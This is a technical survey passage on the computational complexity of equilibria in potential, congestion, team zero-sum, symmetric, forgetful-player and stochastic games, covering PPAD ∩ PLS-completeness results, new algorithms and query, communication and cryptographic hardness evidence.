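The game for Φ has n(2m + 2) + 1 players. Finding a mixed equilibrium of a network coordination game is therefore complete for PPAD ∩ PLS, even if every player has only two actions. Pairwise interactions are the smallest that can make the problem hard, since a player who interacts with nobody can choose their best action.

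### Routing on a grid

For network congestion games, Anagnostides and colleagues adapt a grid from an earlier proof about pure equilibria. Their reduction, which they say seems to have been overlooked before, starts from a network coordination game with N players, two actions each, and payoffs between 0 and 1.

The grid is a triangle made up of the positions in row r and column c with c ≤ r, and traffic moves only right and down. Player i has two actions, numbered 2i − 1 and 2i, and each action is assigned the row and column with its number. To play action r, a player enters row r from the left, follows it to the diagonal, turns down column r and leaves at the bottom. Anagnostides and colleagues call these paths canonical.

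Two canonical paths of different players meet at exactly one position, where they share a link. If k players use this link, each has a delay of w·k, where w is 1 minus the payoff the two players would get from the corresponding pair of actions.

An example is the two-player game from the introduction with its payoffs halved, so that the payoff is 1 at (A, A) and 1/2 at (B, B). The first player's actions A and B are numbered 1 and 2, and the second player's are numbered 3 and 4.

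| Shared link | Actions | w | Delay for one user | Delay for two users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| row 3, column 1 | A and A | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| row 4, column 1 | A and B | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| row 3, column 2 | B and A | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| row 4, column 2 | B and B | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |

If both choose B, the first player uses the link in row 3 alone, with delay 1, and shares the link in row 4 with the second player, also with delay 1. A player thus has some delay even on links they don't share. This part depends only on the player's own action, so a suitable constant on the entrance to each row can even it out. With that correction included, each player's delay from these links is 5/2 at (A, A), 3 at (B, B) and 7/2 if the actions differ, which is always 7/2 minus the player's payoff in the coordination game.

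Players might still combine pieces of canonical paths. To prevent this, each step to the right in row r has a delay of rD, where D is a large number (28 in the example), and steps down have no delay. Further constants on the entrances and exits make these delays add up to the same total on every canonical path, which is 896 in the example.

Steps to the right have the lowest cost in the upper rows, but the triangle limits how far right a player can go before moving down. If a path enters in row r, its step from column j to column j + 1 can't be above row r. It also can't be above row j + 1, because the grid has no positions there. Adding up the lowest-cost steps possible gives a lower bound on the path's cost. Anagnostides and colleagues chose the constants so that this bound is the same whether a player enters and leaves by the same number or switches to their other one.

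Only canonical paths reach the bound. Suppose the first player enters at row 1 and leaves by column 2. The player can't take the lowest-cost route, which would go down to row 2 and turn right there, because row 2 and column 2 both belong to the first player and the construction makes their roads cross without connecting. The player has to go down to row 3 before turning right. That step costs 3 · 28 instead of 2 · 28, which raises the total from 896 to 924. On a canonical path in this example, the shared links cost at most 5, which is too little to make up the difference of 28.

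Every other path therefore has a longer delay than the canonical path with the same entrance, whatever the other players do, even if they randomise. Such a path is strictly dominated, so no player uses it with positive probability in any equilibrium. The decoder only has to read the probability that each player takes each of their two canonical paths.

The theorem is about delays of the form α·k, but some links still have constant delays. Only one player can use any given entrance or exit link, so a constant z there can become z·k. For each step to the right, Anagnostides and colleagues add K = 16N³ auxiliary players who travel only that link, and change its delay from z to z·k/(K + 1). One original player on the link still has a delay of z. Each further original player adds only z/(K + 1), which is too little to make a detour worthwhile. Original players on canonical paths never share these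 links, because each row belongs to a single player. In the example, K is 128 and the grid has six steps to the right, so the two-player game becomes a routing game with 770 players.

Finding a mixed equilibrium of a network congestion game is therefore complete for PPAD ∩ PLS, even if every delay is proportional to the number of users and the network has no directed cycles. The question had been open since at least 2006. The players in this construction have different starts and destinations. If all players have the same start and the same destination, the minimum-cost flow method finds a pure equilibrium in polynomial time.

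Anagnostides and colleagues say they used versions of GPT Pro to explore proof strategies, and GPT 6.0 Astra to do minor derivations and adapt the grid.

### Squares and large coefficients

Because Φ is bilinear, the same proof shows that finding a KKT point of a bilinear polynomial over a box is complete for PPAD ∩ PLS. Hardness therefore does not require squared terms if the coefficients may be very large. Deligkas, Fasoulakis and Ioannidis describe how squared terms and coefficient size interact.

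| Polynomial | Coefficients in binary | Coefficients in unary |
|---|---|---|
| Quadratic | complete for PPAD ∩ PLS | complete for PPAD ∩ PLS |
| Bilinear | complete for PPAD ∩ PLS | polynomial time |

The algorithm for the last case is local search on the corners. It reaches a KKT point quickly if the coefficients are small integers, for the same reason that local search is fast in the Max-Cut game when the weights are small. The large coefficients in Φ come from the weights of the Max-Cut graph. No construction can avoid large coefficients unless every problem in PPAD ∩ PLS has an efficient algorithm.

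With squares, small coefficients are enough, because the variables themselves can supply the precision. Deligkas, Fasoulakis and Ioannidis replace a term such as xy/2^k with a chain of m = k + 2 new variables u_1, …, u_m and the polynomial

3 Σ_{i<m} (2u_i − u_{i+1})² + 9u_m² − 6xu_1 + 6yu_m + x² + y².

For fixed x and y, this polynomial is strictly convex in the new variables, so it has a single minimum, at

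u_i = (2^(1−i) x − 2^(i−m) y)/3.

The influence of x halves with each step along the chain in one direction, and the influence of y halves with each step in the other. At the minimum, the polynomial equals exactly xy/2^k. With k = 1 and x = y = 1, for example, the chain takes the values 1/4, 0 and −1/4, and the polynomial equals 1/2. (The new variables range from −1 to 1, and a final change of scale moves them to the interval from 0 to 1.)

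A bilinear polynomial can't imitate this chain, because it is never strictly convex in any variable. It is still open whether the quadratic problem remains hard when all coefficients are bounded by a constant. Repeating the construction doesn't keep the coefficients bounded, because every chain that involves x adds another x² term, so the coefficient of x² grows with the number of chains.

The quadratic problem has since been used to prove other problems hard. Ghosh and Hollender extended the hardness result from the box to the simplex, where the variables are nonnegative and add up to 1, like the probabilities in a mixed strategy. *Competitive Equilibrium for Linear Chores is CLS-complete* (2026) reduces the quadratic problem to finding equilibrium prices in a market for chores.

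## Other games in the intersection and just outside it

The hard potential games so far have many players. With two or three players, a table of the common payoff is short enough to read through, and its largest entry is an equilibrium. But small games can be hard if the players must all use the same strategy, as Ghosh and Hollender showed, or if they face an opponent. *The Complexity of Symmetric Equilibria in Min-Max Optimization and Team Zero-Sum Games* (Anagnostides, Panageas and colleagues, 2025) proved hardness for two players against one. *The Computational Complexity of Team Zero-Sum Games* (Anagnostides, Panageas and colleagues, 2026) showed that adding a second opponent makes the problem PPAD-complete, so it is not in the intersection unless PPAD is contained in PLS. Hollender, Maystre and Nagarajan studied opponents who don't interact with one another, and Tewolde and colleagues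 studied a single player who forgets earlier choices.

Other problems in the intersection are easier than the complete problems seem to be. In autumn 2026, *A Quasipolynomial Algorithm for ℓ∞ Contractions* (Soleymani and Farina, 2026) gave a fast algorithm for simple stochastic games, and *A Polynomial Algorithm for Stochastic Mean-Payoff Games* (Lu, Xiao and Fang, 2026) gave a polynomial-time algorithm for mean-payoff games without chance.

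| Game | Solution sought | Status | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symmetric two-player game with common payoffs | any equilibrium | polynomial time | Ghosh and Hollender |
| Symmetric two-player game with common payoffs | symmetric equilibrium | complete for PPAD ∩ PLS | Ghosh and Hollender |
| One player with imperfect recall | CDT equilibrium | complete for PPAD ∩ PLS | Tewolde and colleagues |
| Team against one adversary | any equilibrium | complete for PPAD ∩ PLS | Anagnostides and colleagues (2025) |
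| Team against independent adversaries, pairwise payoffs | any equilibrium | complete for PPAD ∩ PLS | Hollender, Maystre and Nagarajan |
| Two teams of at least two players | any equilibrium | PPAD-complete | Anagnostides and colleagues (2026) |
| Potential game with pairwise payoffs | perfect or proper equilibrium | complete for PPAD ∩ PLS | Anagnostides, Balcan and colleagues, for membership |
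| Potential game with larger groups | exact equilibrium | in PLS ∩ FIXP | Etessami and Yannakakis, for FIXP |
| Simple stochastic game | optimal strategies | at most quasipolynomial time | Soleymani and Farina |
| Mean-payoff or parity game without chance | optimal strategies | polynomial time | Lu and colleagues |

### When both players must do the same

A two-player game is symmetric if swapping the players changes nothing. If the players also always receive the same payoff, a single matrix A with a_ij = a_ji describes the game. Nash proved that every symmetric game has a symmetric equilibrium, in which both players use the same mixed strategy.

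Suppose two players each choose one of two tasks, and both earn 1 if they choose different tasks and 0 otherwise. The largest entries of the payoff table give two pure equilibria, and in both the players choose different tasks. In the only symmetric equilibrium, both players randomise evenly, for an expected payoff of 1/2. Symmetric equilibria matter when nothing distinguishes the players, because they then have no way to agree on who takes which task.

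If both players use the strategy x, their expected payoff is

xᵀAx = Σ_i Σ_j a_ij x_i x_j.

When A is symmetric, the slope of xᵀAx in x_i is 2(Ax)_i, twice what a player earns by choosing action i against an opponent who plays x. At a KKT point for maximising this function over the simplex, every action with positive probability has the largest slope. That is also the condition for x to be a best reply to itself, so the symmetric equilibria are exactly the KKT points.

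In the example, the function is 2x(1 − x), which has its maximum at x = 1/2. If the players could choose different probabilities p and q, the potential would be p(1 − q) + q(1 − p), which has a saddle point at (1/2, 1/2). The potential rises from there only if p and q move in opposite directions, but symmetry requires p = q.

With this requirement, the payoff also contains the square terms a_ii x_i², which had to be removed for network coordination games. Linear terms can be included too. Since the probabilities add up to 1, we can replace b_i x_i with b_i x_i(x_1 + … + x_n) without changing the KKT points. Any quadratic polynomial over the simplex therefore gives a game of this kind, and Ghosh and Hollender obtain completeness from their hardness result for such polynomials. Earlier restrictions of two-player games were all either solvable in polynomial time, like zero-sum games, or PPAD-complete,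 like games whose payoffs are all 0 or 1.

They also derive a version in which a solver may return any equilibrium. In an imitation game, a matrix A gives the first player's payoffs, and the second player earns 1 for choosing the same action as the first and 0 otherwise. Here A is again symmetric. Let y be the second player's strategy in an equilibrium. The second player uses only actions that the first player is most likely to choose. The first player plays each of these actions with positive probability, so each is a best reply to y. Therefore y is a best reply to itself, and both players using y is a symmetric equilibrium of the common-payoff game.

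The imitation game for the two tasks is matching pennies, which has no potential because in its only equilibrium both players randomise evenly. So a game without a potential can still have its equilibria at the KKT points of a single function.

### One player who forgets

A forgetful player faces a similar problem alone. In the absent-minded driver problem of Piccione and Rubinstein, a driver passes two exits that look the same and can't remember whether one has already gone by. Leaving at the first exit pays 0, leaving at the second pays 4, and driving past both pays 1. If the driver continues with probability p at each exit, the expected payoff is

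4p(1 − p) + p² = 4p − 3p²,

which is largest at p = 2/3.

A strategy is a causal decision theory (CDT) equilibrium if the player never gains by changing only the current choice, assuming that every other choice follows the strategy, including choices at other moments that look the same to the player. The player weighs the possible positions by how often the strategy reaches them.

The driver always reaches the first exit and reaches the second with probability p. At the first exit, continuing is worth 4(1 − p) + p = 4 − 3p more than leaving. At the second it is worth 3 less. The weighted gain from continuing is

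(4 − 3p) − 3p = 4 − 6p,

which is also the slope of the expected payoff. The only CDT equilibrium is therefore p = 2/3. In general, the CDT equilibria are the KKT points of the expected payoff, a polynomial in the player's choice probabilities.

We can treat a player who forgets an earlier choice as two players with the same payoff, one who made that choice and one who chooses now. Any network coordination game translates directly into a one-player game with this kind of forgetting. Chance picks an edge at random, and the player chooses an action for one endpoint and then for the other, knowing each time only which node the choice is for. The expected payoff is the potential divided by the number of edges, so the CDT equilibria are the mixed equilibria of the original game. With two actions per player, the game tree has only four outcomes for each edge.

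This translation carries over the hardness of network coordination games, but Tewolde and colleagues had already proved in 2023 that finding a CDT equilibrium is complete for PPAD ∩ PLS. Finding the strategy with the highest expected payoff is harder still. It is NP-hard, because such a strategy for the Max-Cut game would give a heaviest cut. A player who remembers everything, however, can find a best strategy efficiently by working backwards from the end of the tree.

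### Two players against one

In a team zero-sum game, every member of one team receives a payoff U and every member of the other receives −U. With one player on each team, this is an ordinary zero-sum game, which linear programming can solve. With a large team against one adversary, the problem is at least as hard as finding a mixed equilibrium of an identical-interest game, because the adversary may have no influence on the payoffs. These results left open the case of a small team whose payoff table we can write out in full.

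Anagnostides and colleagues (2025) settled it by starting from symmetric equilibria and using the adversary to force the two team members to play the same strategy. A simplified version, for exact equilibria, shows how this can work. Let A be a symmetric n × n matrix of common payoffs between 0 and 1, and let the team members play x and y. The adversary picks an action i and bets either that the first member plays it more often than the second or that the second plays it more often. The bets win K(x_i − y_i) and K(y_i − x_i) from the team, for some K larger than n. If z_i is the probability of the first bet on i minus the probability of the second, the team's payoff is

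xᵀAy − K Σ_i z_i(x_i − y_i).

Suppose x and y differ. The adversary bets only on the actions with the largest gap, and always on the correct side. If the adversary bets that the first member overplays i, this member could switch from i to some action that the second member plays more often, avoiding a loss of at least Kz_i. The switch lowers the member's payoff from A by at most 1, so in equilibrium z_i is at most 1/K. The same limit applies to bets against the second member. The probabilities of all the bets therefore add up to at most n/K, which is less than 1. But they must add up to 1 because the adversary always makes some bet, so x and y can't differ.

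When x = y, the adversary's bets win nothing on average, but it may still place them and distort the team's incentives. The first member expects (Ax)_i − Kz_i from action i, and the second expects (Ax)_i + Kz_i. Every action they use maximises both expressions, so it also maximises their sum, 2(Ax)_i. Therefore x is a symmetric equilibrium strategy of the original game.

All the interactions here are between pairs of players. Anagnostides and colleagues (2025) show that without this restriction, a game with two players against one can have a unique equilibrium with irrational probabilities.

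The adversary doesn't destroy the argument from local search, because the team can measure its progress by its worst case,

φ(x) = min_b U(x, b),

where x now stands for the strategies of the whole team and b ranges over the adversary's actions. In matching pennies, if the player who wants to match shows heads with probability p, the worst case is −|2p − 1|. The players' own improving moves go round in circles, but this function has a single peak, at p = 1/2.

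At a point where φ can't rise to first order, some mixture of the adversary's best replies gives no team member a profitable deviation, and a linear program can find that mixture. The function φ has kinks where the adversary's best reply changes, so proving membership in CLS requires smoothing them out. Anagnostides, Kalogiannis and colleagues proved membership in 2023.

Several adversaries cause no further difficulty if they affect only the team and not one another. For a fixed team strategy, U is then a sum with one term per adversary, so each adversary can minimise their own term separately. Hollender, Maystre and Nagarajan proved that finding an equilibrium in such games with pairwise payoffs is complete for PPAD ∩ PLS. If the adversaries can also affect one another, the hardness result still holds, but the proof of membership no longer applies.

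### Two against two

The local-search argument fails when the adversaries interact, because they must randomise independently. Suppose one player picks heads or tails, and two opponents win 1 if both name the chosen side. If the player picks heads with probability p, the opponents' best joint reply wins max(p, 1 − p) on average, which is smallest at p = 1/2. To win half the time and still keep the player at p = 1/2, the opponents would have to name heads together half the time and tails together the other half, which they can't do without a shared coin. If each opponent randomises evenly, the three players are in equilibrium, but the opponents win only 1/4 of the time.

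The worst-case function therefore describes opponents who coordinate their random choices, and its stationary points need not correspond to equilibria. In this example we could avoid the problem by treating the single player as the adversary. With at least two players on each side, the problem arises whichever side we treat as the adversary.

A theorem of Anagnostides and colleagues (June 2026) makes it unlikely that another potential could repair the argument, because PLS would then contain PPAD. For a team against one adversary, an algorithm can find an ε-equilibrium in time polynomial in the size of the game and 1/ε. But with two players on each side, the problem is PPAD-complete even when ε is only inverse-polynomial in the size of the game.

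Their proof adapts a reduction by Bernasconi and Castiglioni, in which a solution of the game solves one of two embedded problems. One problem is a circuit whose nodes take the values 0, 1 or undecided. The other is to find a point in a box that satisfies the KKT conditions with a given linear map in place of the gradient. This map need not be the gradient of any function. Both problems are PPAD-hard, so we can encode the same End-of-Line instance in each, and the equilibrium gives a solution to that instance whichever problem it solves.

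The first version of the game contains products of three variables that belong to the same team, which would require teams of three. The identity

6xyz = (x + y + z)³ − (x + y)³ − (x + z)³ − (y + z)³ + x³ + y³ + z³

turns such a product into a combination of cubes. Anagnostides and colleagues (2026) then approximate each cube by a family of tangent lines, with additional variables that select the right tangent. A tangent is linear, so multiplying it by the probability of selecting it gives only products of two variables.

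Approximating t³ on [0, 1] by its tangents at 101 evenly spaced points gives an error below 0.0001. Reducing the error to 2^(−100) would take about 2^50 tangents. The method therefore suits a problem that is already hard at polynomially small precision, but it can't be used to prove hardness for finding KKT points, where ε has to be exponentially small.

The theorem also holds when all payoffs come from interactions between pairs of players. Cai and Daskalakis studied networks of players divided into groups, with common payoffs within each group and zero-sum games between groups. They proved PPAD-hardness for three groups in 2011, but the case of two groups was open until this result.

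### Perfect and proper equilibria

A problem can stay in the intersection even under a stricter equilibrium concept. Roger Myerson's 1978 example is a two-player game with these common payoffs.

| | Second player: A | Second player: B | Second player: C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First player: A** | 1 | 0 | −9 |
| **First player: B** | 0 | 0 | −7 |
| **First player: C** | −9 | −7 | −7 |

The profiles (A, A), (B, B) and (C, C) are all equilibria. A perfect equilibrium is a limit, as ε goes to 0, of profiles in which players choose every action with positive probability but choose any action that isn't a best reply with probability at most ε. This excludes (C, C), because B is better than C as soon as the other player might choose A or B by mistake. It allows (B, B), because if the opponent mistakenly plays A and C with probability δ each, B earns −7δ on average and A earns −8δ.

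A proper equilibrium also requires players to make a mistake less often the more it lowers their payoff. If one action is worse than another, its probability may be at most ε times the other's. Near (B, B), playing C by mistake lowers a player's payoff by about 7 and playing A barely changes it, so C must be much rarer than A. But once A is more than twice as likely as C, A is a better reply than B, so (B, B) is not proper. Only (A, A) is proper.

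Finding either kind of equilibrium can be framed as a search for KKT points. For perfect equilibria, we require every action to have probability at least ε and look for a KKT point of the potential among the strategies that meet this requirement. At such a point, any action that isn't a best reply has probability exactly ε.

For proper equilibria with three actions, we can restrict each player to a set of strategies built from the probabilities 1, ε and ε², each divided by 1 + ε + ε². The set contains every strategy that assigns these probabilities to the actions in some order, and all weighted averages of those strategies. With ε = 1/10, the probabilities are about 0.901, 0.090 and 0.009. A player who maximises expected payoff over this set gives the largest probability to the best action and the smallest to the worst, which produces the required ratios. With n actions there are n! orders,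 but sorting the actions by payoff finds the right one.

If all payoffs come from interactions between pairs of players, the equilibrium conditions are linear once we know which constraints hold with equality. An ε with polynomially many digits is then small enough to recover the limit exactly. Anagnostides, Balcan and colleagues place perfect and proper equilibria of pairwise potential games in CLS. Each of these is also a Nash equilibrium, so the hardness proof for network coordination games applies to them too.

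Larger groups make exact equilibria more difficult, even without refinements. Suppose three players each choose 0 or 1, and their common payoff is 0, −1, −3/2 or −1/2 when zero, one, two or three of them choose 1. Everyone choosing 0 is an equilibrium, and so is everyone choosing 1. If each of the others chooses 1 with probability x, a player gains

−(1 − x)² − x(1 − x) + x² = x² + x − 1

by choosing 1 instead of 0. So there is also a mixed equilibrium with x = (√5 − 1)/2, which is irrational.

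The PPAD method may lead to a point near such an equilibrium, and rounding the probabilities there cannot give an exact one. Finding an exact equilibrium of a general potential game is in PLS, because a pure equilibrium suffices, and in FIXP, because equilibria are fixed points of Nash's function, but no one has shown that it is in PPAD.

### Problems with only one solution

The hardness proofs for potential games construct games with many equilibria, but some problems in the intersection have a single solution. Many of these belong to a subclass called UEOPL, which *Unique End of Potential Line* defines by restricting End-of-Potential-Line to graphs that should contain only one path, starting at the known source.

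No quick test can confirm that a graph has only one path, so evidence of a second path also counts as a solution. This evidence may be another node where a path starts, or two nodes x and y, neither at the end of a path, where y's potential is at least x's but below that of x's successor. If potentials rise along a single path, no node other than x can have a potential in that range. UEOPL is contained in PPAD ∩ PLS and may be smaller.

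Simple stochastic games are the best-known games in the intersection. Two players, Max and Min, move a token along the edges of a graph. Max chooses the next edge at some vertices, Min chooses it at others, and it is random at the rest. Max wants the token to reach a target, and Min wants to prevent this. The value of a vertex is the probability that the token reaches the target from there under optimal play. It equals the largest value among the next vertices at a Max vertex, the smallest at a Min vertex, and the average at a random vertex.

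In a mean-payoff game, each edge has a reward, and one player tries to maximize the long-run average reward while the other tries to minimize it. In a parity game, each vertex has a number, and the winner depends on whether the largest number that appears infinitely often is even or odd. Parity games reduce to mean-payoff games, which reduce to simple stochastic games.

The values are a fixed point of the map defined by their equations. If we also multiply all future values by 1 − γ for a small γ > 0, the map becomes a contraction. Changing each value by at most d changes each output by at most (1 − γ)d, because maxima, minima and averages never increase differences. By Banach's theorem, the new map has exactly one fixed point, which determines the optimal strategies of the original game when γ is small enough. Applying the map repeatedly converges to this point, but if γ is 2^(−100), it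 can take about 2^100 applications to reduce the error noticeably.

### Faster algorithms and what they imply

Chen and Li (2026), in *A Decomposition Theorem and a Simple Algorithm for Contraction Fixed Points*, credit Feodorov and Haslebacher with the first deterministic subexponential algorithm for simple stochastic and mean-payoff games. Quasipolynomial algorithms followed in October 2026. They run in time 2^((log n)^c) for a constant c, which grows faster than any polynomial but much more slowly than an exponential. Such algorithms had existed for parity games since 2017.

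The catalogue *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) lists quasipolynomial algorithms, produced by an AI system, for mean-payoff, stochastic and parity games. They appear in the 722 mathematical manuscripts that OpenAI released on the night of 6 October 2026, according to *Open No More* (Fortnow, 2026). The algorithms use the structure of these games, in particular that raising the value of one vertex never lowers another's.

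Soleymani and Farina worked at the same time and needed only the contraction property. Their algorithm maintains a cube that contains the fixed point. In every coordinate, at least one of the two opposite faces is at least half the cube's width from the fixed point, so that face can move inwards by an eighth of the width and the cube will still contain the fixed point. Reducing the width from 1 to 2^(−100) takes 520 such rounds.

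The difficulty is finding which face is safe to move. The algorithm splits the coordinates into two halves and solves a smaller fixed-point problem for each. This gives a reliable answer only if the fixed point is extremely close to a face. The algorithm therefore runs many such tests and combines the answers by majority vote, a technique called boosting in machine learning. In d dimensions, the total time is at most (log(1/(γε)))^(C log² d) for a constant C.

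Such an algorithm makes it unlikely that simple stochastic games are complete for PPAD ∩ PLS. If they were, every problem in the intersection would have a quasipolynomial algorithm, including finding a mixed equilibrium of a congestion game. This is because a reduction can enlarge an input of length n to at most n^k for some constant k, which multiplies log n by k and keeps the running time quasipolynomial. The same reasoning applies to completeness for UEOPL.

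In November, Lu and colleagues went further for mean-payoff games with few random vertices. Their algorithm takes N^(O(2^k)) arithmetic operations on a graph of size N with k random vertices, whatever the size of the rewards. This is polynomial for k = 0, so deterministic mean-payoff games can be solved in polynomial time, as can parity games, which reduce to them. These games can be complete for the intersection only if every problem in it has a polynomial-time algorithm.

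The algorithm first solves a discounted version of the game. It keeps one strategy for each player and computes what each strategy guarantees. The two guarantees lie on either side of the true value, and every round at least halves the largest gap between them. The positive gaps that can occur fall into polynomially many ranges, and the largest gap stays in each range for at most polynomially many rounds. The total number of rounds is therefore bounded by a polynomial that doesn't depend on the rewards.

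Lu and colleagues handle a random vertex by replacing it with an end point of unknown value x and searching for the x that equals the average value of the next vertices. Removing each random vertex this way roughly squares the running time, which is why the exponent is 2^k.

One of their lemmas seems to imply more than the main theorem. It gives an algorithm for any map on a d-dimensional cube that never increases the largest coordinate difference between two points. The algorithm finds a point that the map moves by at most 2^(−q), in time polynomial in d and q. Combined with the reduction that Soleymani and Farina describe, this would make simple stochastic games with any number of random vertices solvable in polynomial time, though Lu and colleagues do not state this.

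The same month, *A Polynomial-Time Algorithm for ARRIVAL* (2026) showed that another contraction problem is easy. In ARRIVAL, a train runs through a network where each junction sends it alternately along one of two tracks, and the problem is to decide whether it reaches its destination. The route is deterministic but can be exponentially long. The algorithm works with functions that give the number of departures along each track, rather than following the route step by step. It computes selected parts exactly and uses averages elsewhere.

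## How strong the evidence is that these problems are hard

Completeness shows that either all the complete problems in a class have polynomial-time algorithms or none do, but it doesn't show that any of them is hard. A polynomial-time algorithm for finding mixed equilibria of congestion games would give one for every problem in PPAD ∩ PLS. Nobody has found such an algorithm, but for decades nobody found one for mean-payoff games either, until Lu and colleagues did in November 2026.

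A proof that no efficient algorithm exists for these problems would also prove P ≠ NP, so the available evidence is indirect. Some lower bounds need no assumptions but apply only to the number of queries or messages, while cryptographic results cover all efficient algorithms but depend on unproved assumptions. Anagnostides and colleagues call CLS-hardness strong evidence of intractability and cite *Hardness of Continuous Local Search*, in which Hubáček and Yogev obtained the first results of both kinds for CLS.

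### Counting queries

Hubáček and Yogev work with End-of-Metered-Line, which is closely related to End-of-Potential-Line. Each node's number should count the steps along the path, starting at 1 at the known source and rising by exactly 1 with every step. Nodes off the path may have the number 0, and a node where the count is wrong is also a solution.

Hubáček and Yogev prove their bound in the black-box model, where an algorithm names a node and learns its predecessor, successor and number, and only these queries count. They show that a randomised algorithm that succeeds with probability 2/3 needs at least about 2^(n/2)/√n queries in the worst case, where n is the number of bits in a node's name. For n = 100 that is roughly 10^14, ignoring a constant factor.

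The hard inputs are built from a hidden random walk. Each node's name has two parts of about n/2 bits: the position of a walk that flips one random bit at a time, and a counter that advances after each flip. The counter already determines how far along the path a node is, so the odometer adds no information. An algorithm that tries to jump ahead can compute the counter value there, but it would have to guess the walk's position among more than 2^(n/2) possibilities. Following the path from its start takes about 1.5 · 2^(n/2)/√n steps, so on these inputs no method is faster by more than a constant factor.

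Hubáček and Yogev extend the bound to continuous functions by drawing the path as a staircase in a square. They place a node with number i in the i-th block along the diagonal, so the path only runs right and up, and the sum of the two coordinates can serve as the potential along it. Solving Continuous Localopt to n binary digits therefore takes at least 2^(cn) queries for some constant c > 0.

A query bound is useful only if the input is too long to read. A network coordination game has a short description, so an algorithm can read all of it. The bound also doesn't rule out a faster algorithm that inspects the circuits.

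### Players who know only their own payoffs

Another unconditional bound applies directly to games. Babichenko and Rubinstein consider a potential game between two players, each of whom has N actions and knows only their own payoffs. The players can do unlimited computation, and the bound is on the number of bits they must exchange to agree on an equilibrium.

Two players with identical interests can find an equilibrium without communicating, because both know the potential and can pick the same maximum. In other potential games, each player knows the potential only up to an amount that depends on the other player's action. Babichenko and Rubinstein prove that the players must exchange at least about N^c bits in this case, for some constant c > 0, even if they make random choices, settle for a mixed equilibrium and accept an error that is polynomially small in N.

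The players never need more than on the order of N log N bits. Suppose they take turns announcing best replies. After the first player moves to action a and the second replies, the potential is at its maximum for a. It only rises from then on, so the first player never returns to a. Each player therefore makes at most N moves, and each move takes log N bits to describe. Nobody has closed the gap between N^c and N log N.

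For n players with two actions each, the lower bound is 2^(Ω(√n)) bits and the upper bound is 2^(O(n)). The lower bound has √n in the exponent because the proof uses a separate team of about √n players for each coordinate of a point, representing the coordinate by the average of the team's actions, so the hard function can have only about √n coordinates.

The proof turns a path with a step count into a function that is hard to optimise locally. The players increase its value by imitating each other, as in the congestion-game proof. The proof also splits the information about the function so that neither player can evaluate it alone. Each player's action includes a report of their share, and reporting correctly raises their payoff far more than any improvement in the function does. In the version with many players, moving to a new point would require the reports to change simultaneously, so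 Babichenko and Rubinstein use two sets of reporting players. One set updates while the other players rely on the second set.

The same bounds hold for congestion games in which players don't know the costs of resources that only others can use. These bounds reflect the information players lack, not the difficulty of computing an equilibrium. Someone who has both payoff tables can solve the two-player game by reading through them, and players in a succinctly described game could send one another the whole description in polynomially many bits.

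### Turning a slow computation into a path

For algorithms that can read the entire input, the evidence comes from cryptography. It starts from a computation that takes a huge number of steps and that nobody knows how to shorten. Each state leads to the next, so the states form a path that ends at the result. An End-of-Line instance also needs a way to step backwards and a way to recognise strings that are not states.

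Suppose we have a verifier, an efficient program that checks whether a string is the i-th state. A method due to Charles Bennett then makes the path reversible. Each node is a short list of states with their step numbers, and we may add or remove state i only if state i − 1 is on the list or is the start. With room for two states, we can reach state 3 through the lists

{1}, {1, 2}, {2}, {2, 3}.

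We can undo every move by repeating the computation that made it. A list with room for t states can reach state 2^t − 1, so room for 100 states is enough for more than 10^30 steps.

The order of moves is fixed, so the step numbers on a list determine how many moves came before it, and this count is the odometer reading. The verifier detects lists with false states, and the circuits turn these lists into isolated nodes with the number 0. A single path remains, and its only unknown end contains the result of the computation, so an algorithm that finds this end has found a shortcut to that result.

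The verifier is hard to build, because the obvious way to check the i-th state is to repeat i steps. Bitansky, Paneth and Rosen solved this in 2015 with program obfuscation, which rewrites a program so that it still works but hides how it works. Their program contains a secret key. Given a number i and the correct secret tag for i, it returns i + 1 and the next tag. They needed indistinguishability obfuscation, which requires that if two programs of the same size compute the same function, nobody can tell their rewritten versions apart.

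Hubáček and Yogev extended this theorem from PPAD to CLS by adding the odometer. Their result assumes the existence of indistinguishability obfuscation and one-way permutations, which are one-to-one functions that are easy to compute but hard to invert.

Another slow computation is repeated squaring, which squares a number x T times and keeps only the remainder modulo N after each step, where N is the product of two secret primes. Anyone who knows the primes can take a shortcut by reducing the exponent first. For example, with N = 77 = 7 · 11 and x = 2, exponents matter only modulo 6 · 10 = 60. A hundred squarings give 2 to the power 2^100, and 2^100 leaves remainder 16 modulo 60, so the answer is the remainder of 2^16 modulo 77, which is 9. Without the factors of a large N, no known method is much faster than doing all the squarings.

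Each state comes with a short proof that i squarings lead to it, which makes the state checkable. In an interactive proof, a verifier asks random questions that a cheating prover probably can't answer. The Fiat–Shamir method computes the questions by hashing the transcript so far, so the prover can write the whole proof alone. The proof for step i must be easy to update to one for step i + 1. Finding two valid proofs for the same state must also be infeasible, since the second would create an extra node.

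The method is sound if no efficient cheater can use it to prove a false statement. *PPAD-Hardness via Iterated Squaring Modulo a Composite* (Choudhuri, Hubacek and colleagues, 2019) treats the hash function as a random oracle, a completely random function that everybody can query. Under that idealisation, End-of-Line is at least as hard as repeated squaring. In 2022, Bitansky, Choudhuri and colleagues replaced the idealisation with the assumption that learning with errors (LWE) is hard. LWE is the problem of recovering a secret vector from linear equations modulo a number q, each with a small error added. A fast algorithm for End-of-Line would therefore break either LWE or repeated squaring.

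The earlier cryptographic proofs for PPAD also apply to mixed equilibria in potential games. According to *TFNP in the Random Oracle Model* (Fleming, Göös and colleagues, 2026), these proofs all produce problems in UEOPL, the subclass of PPAD ∩ PLS for problems whose graphs should contain only one path. If UEOPL is hard, so is every problem complete for PPAD ∩ PLS.

Proving that PLS alone is hard requires weaker assumptions. In *On the Cryptographic Hardness of Local Search*, Bitansky and Gerichter (2020) dropped the requirement that proofs be unique, because in PLS many candidate solutions may lead to the same improved one. They proved PLS hard with a random oracle and no further assumption.

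### Hard instances from a random function

In November 2026, Fleming and colleagues showed that PPAD is also hard with only a random oracle, which answered a long-standing question. They describe an efficient way to sample End-of-Line instances, and any solver that makes polynomially many queries to the oracle has only a negligible probability of solving them. ChatGPT 6 found the proof after the researchers gave it two of their other results, and the researchers then simplified the proof.

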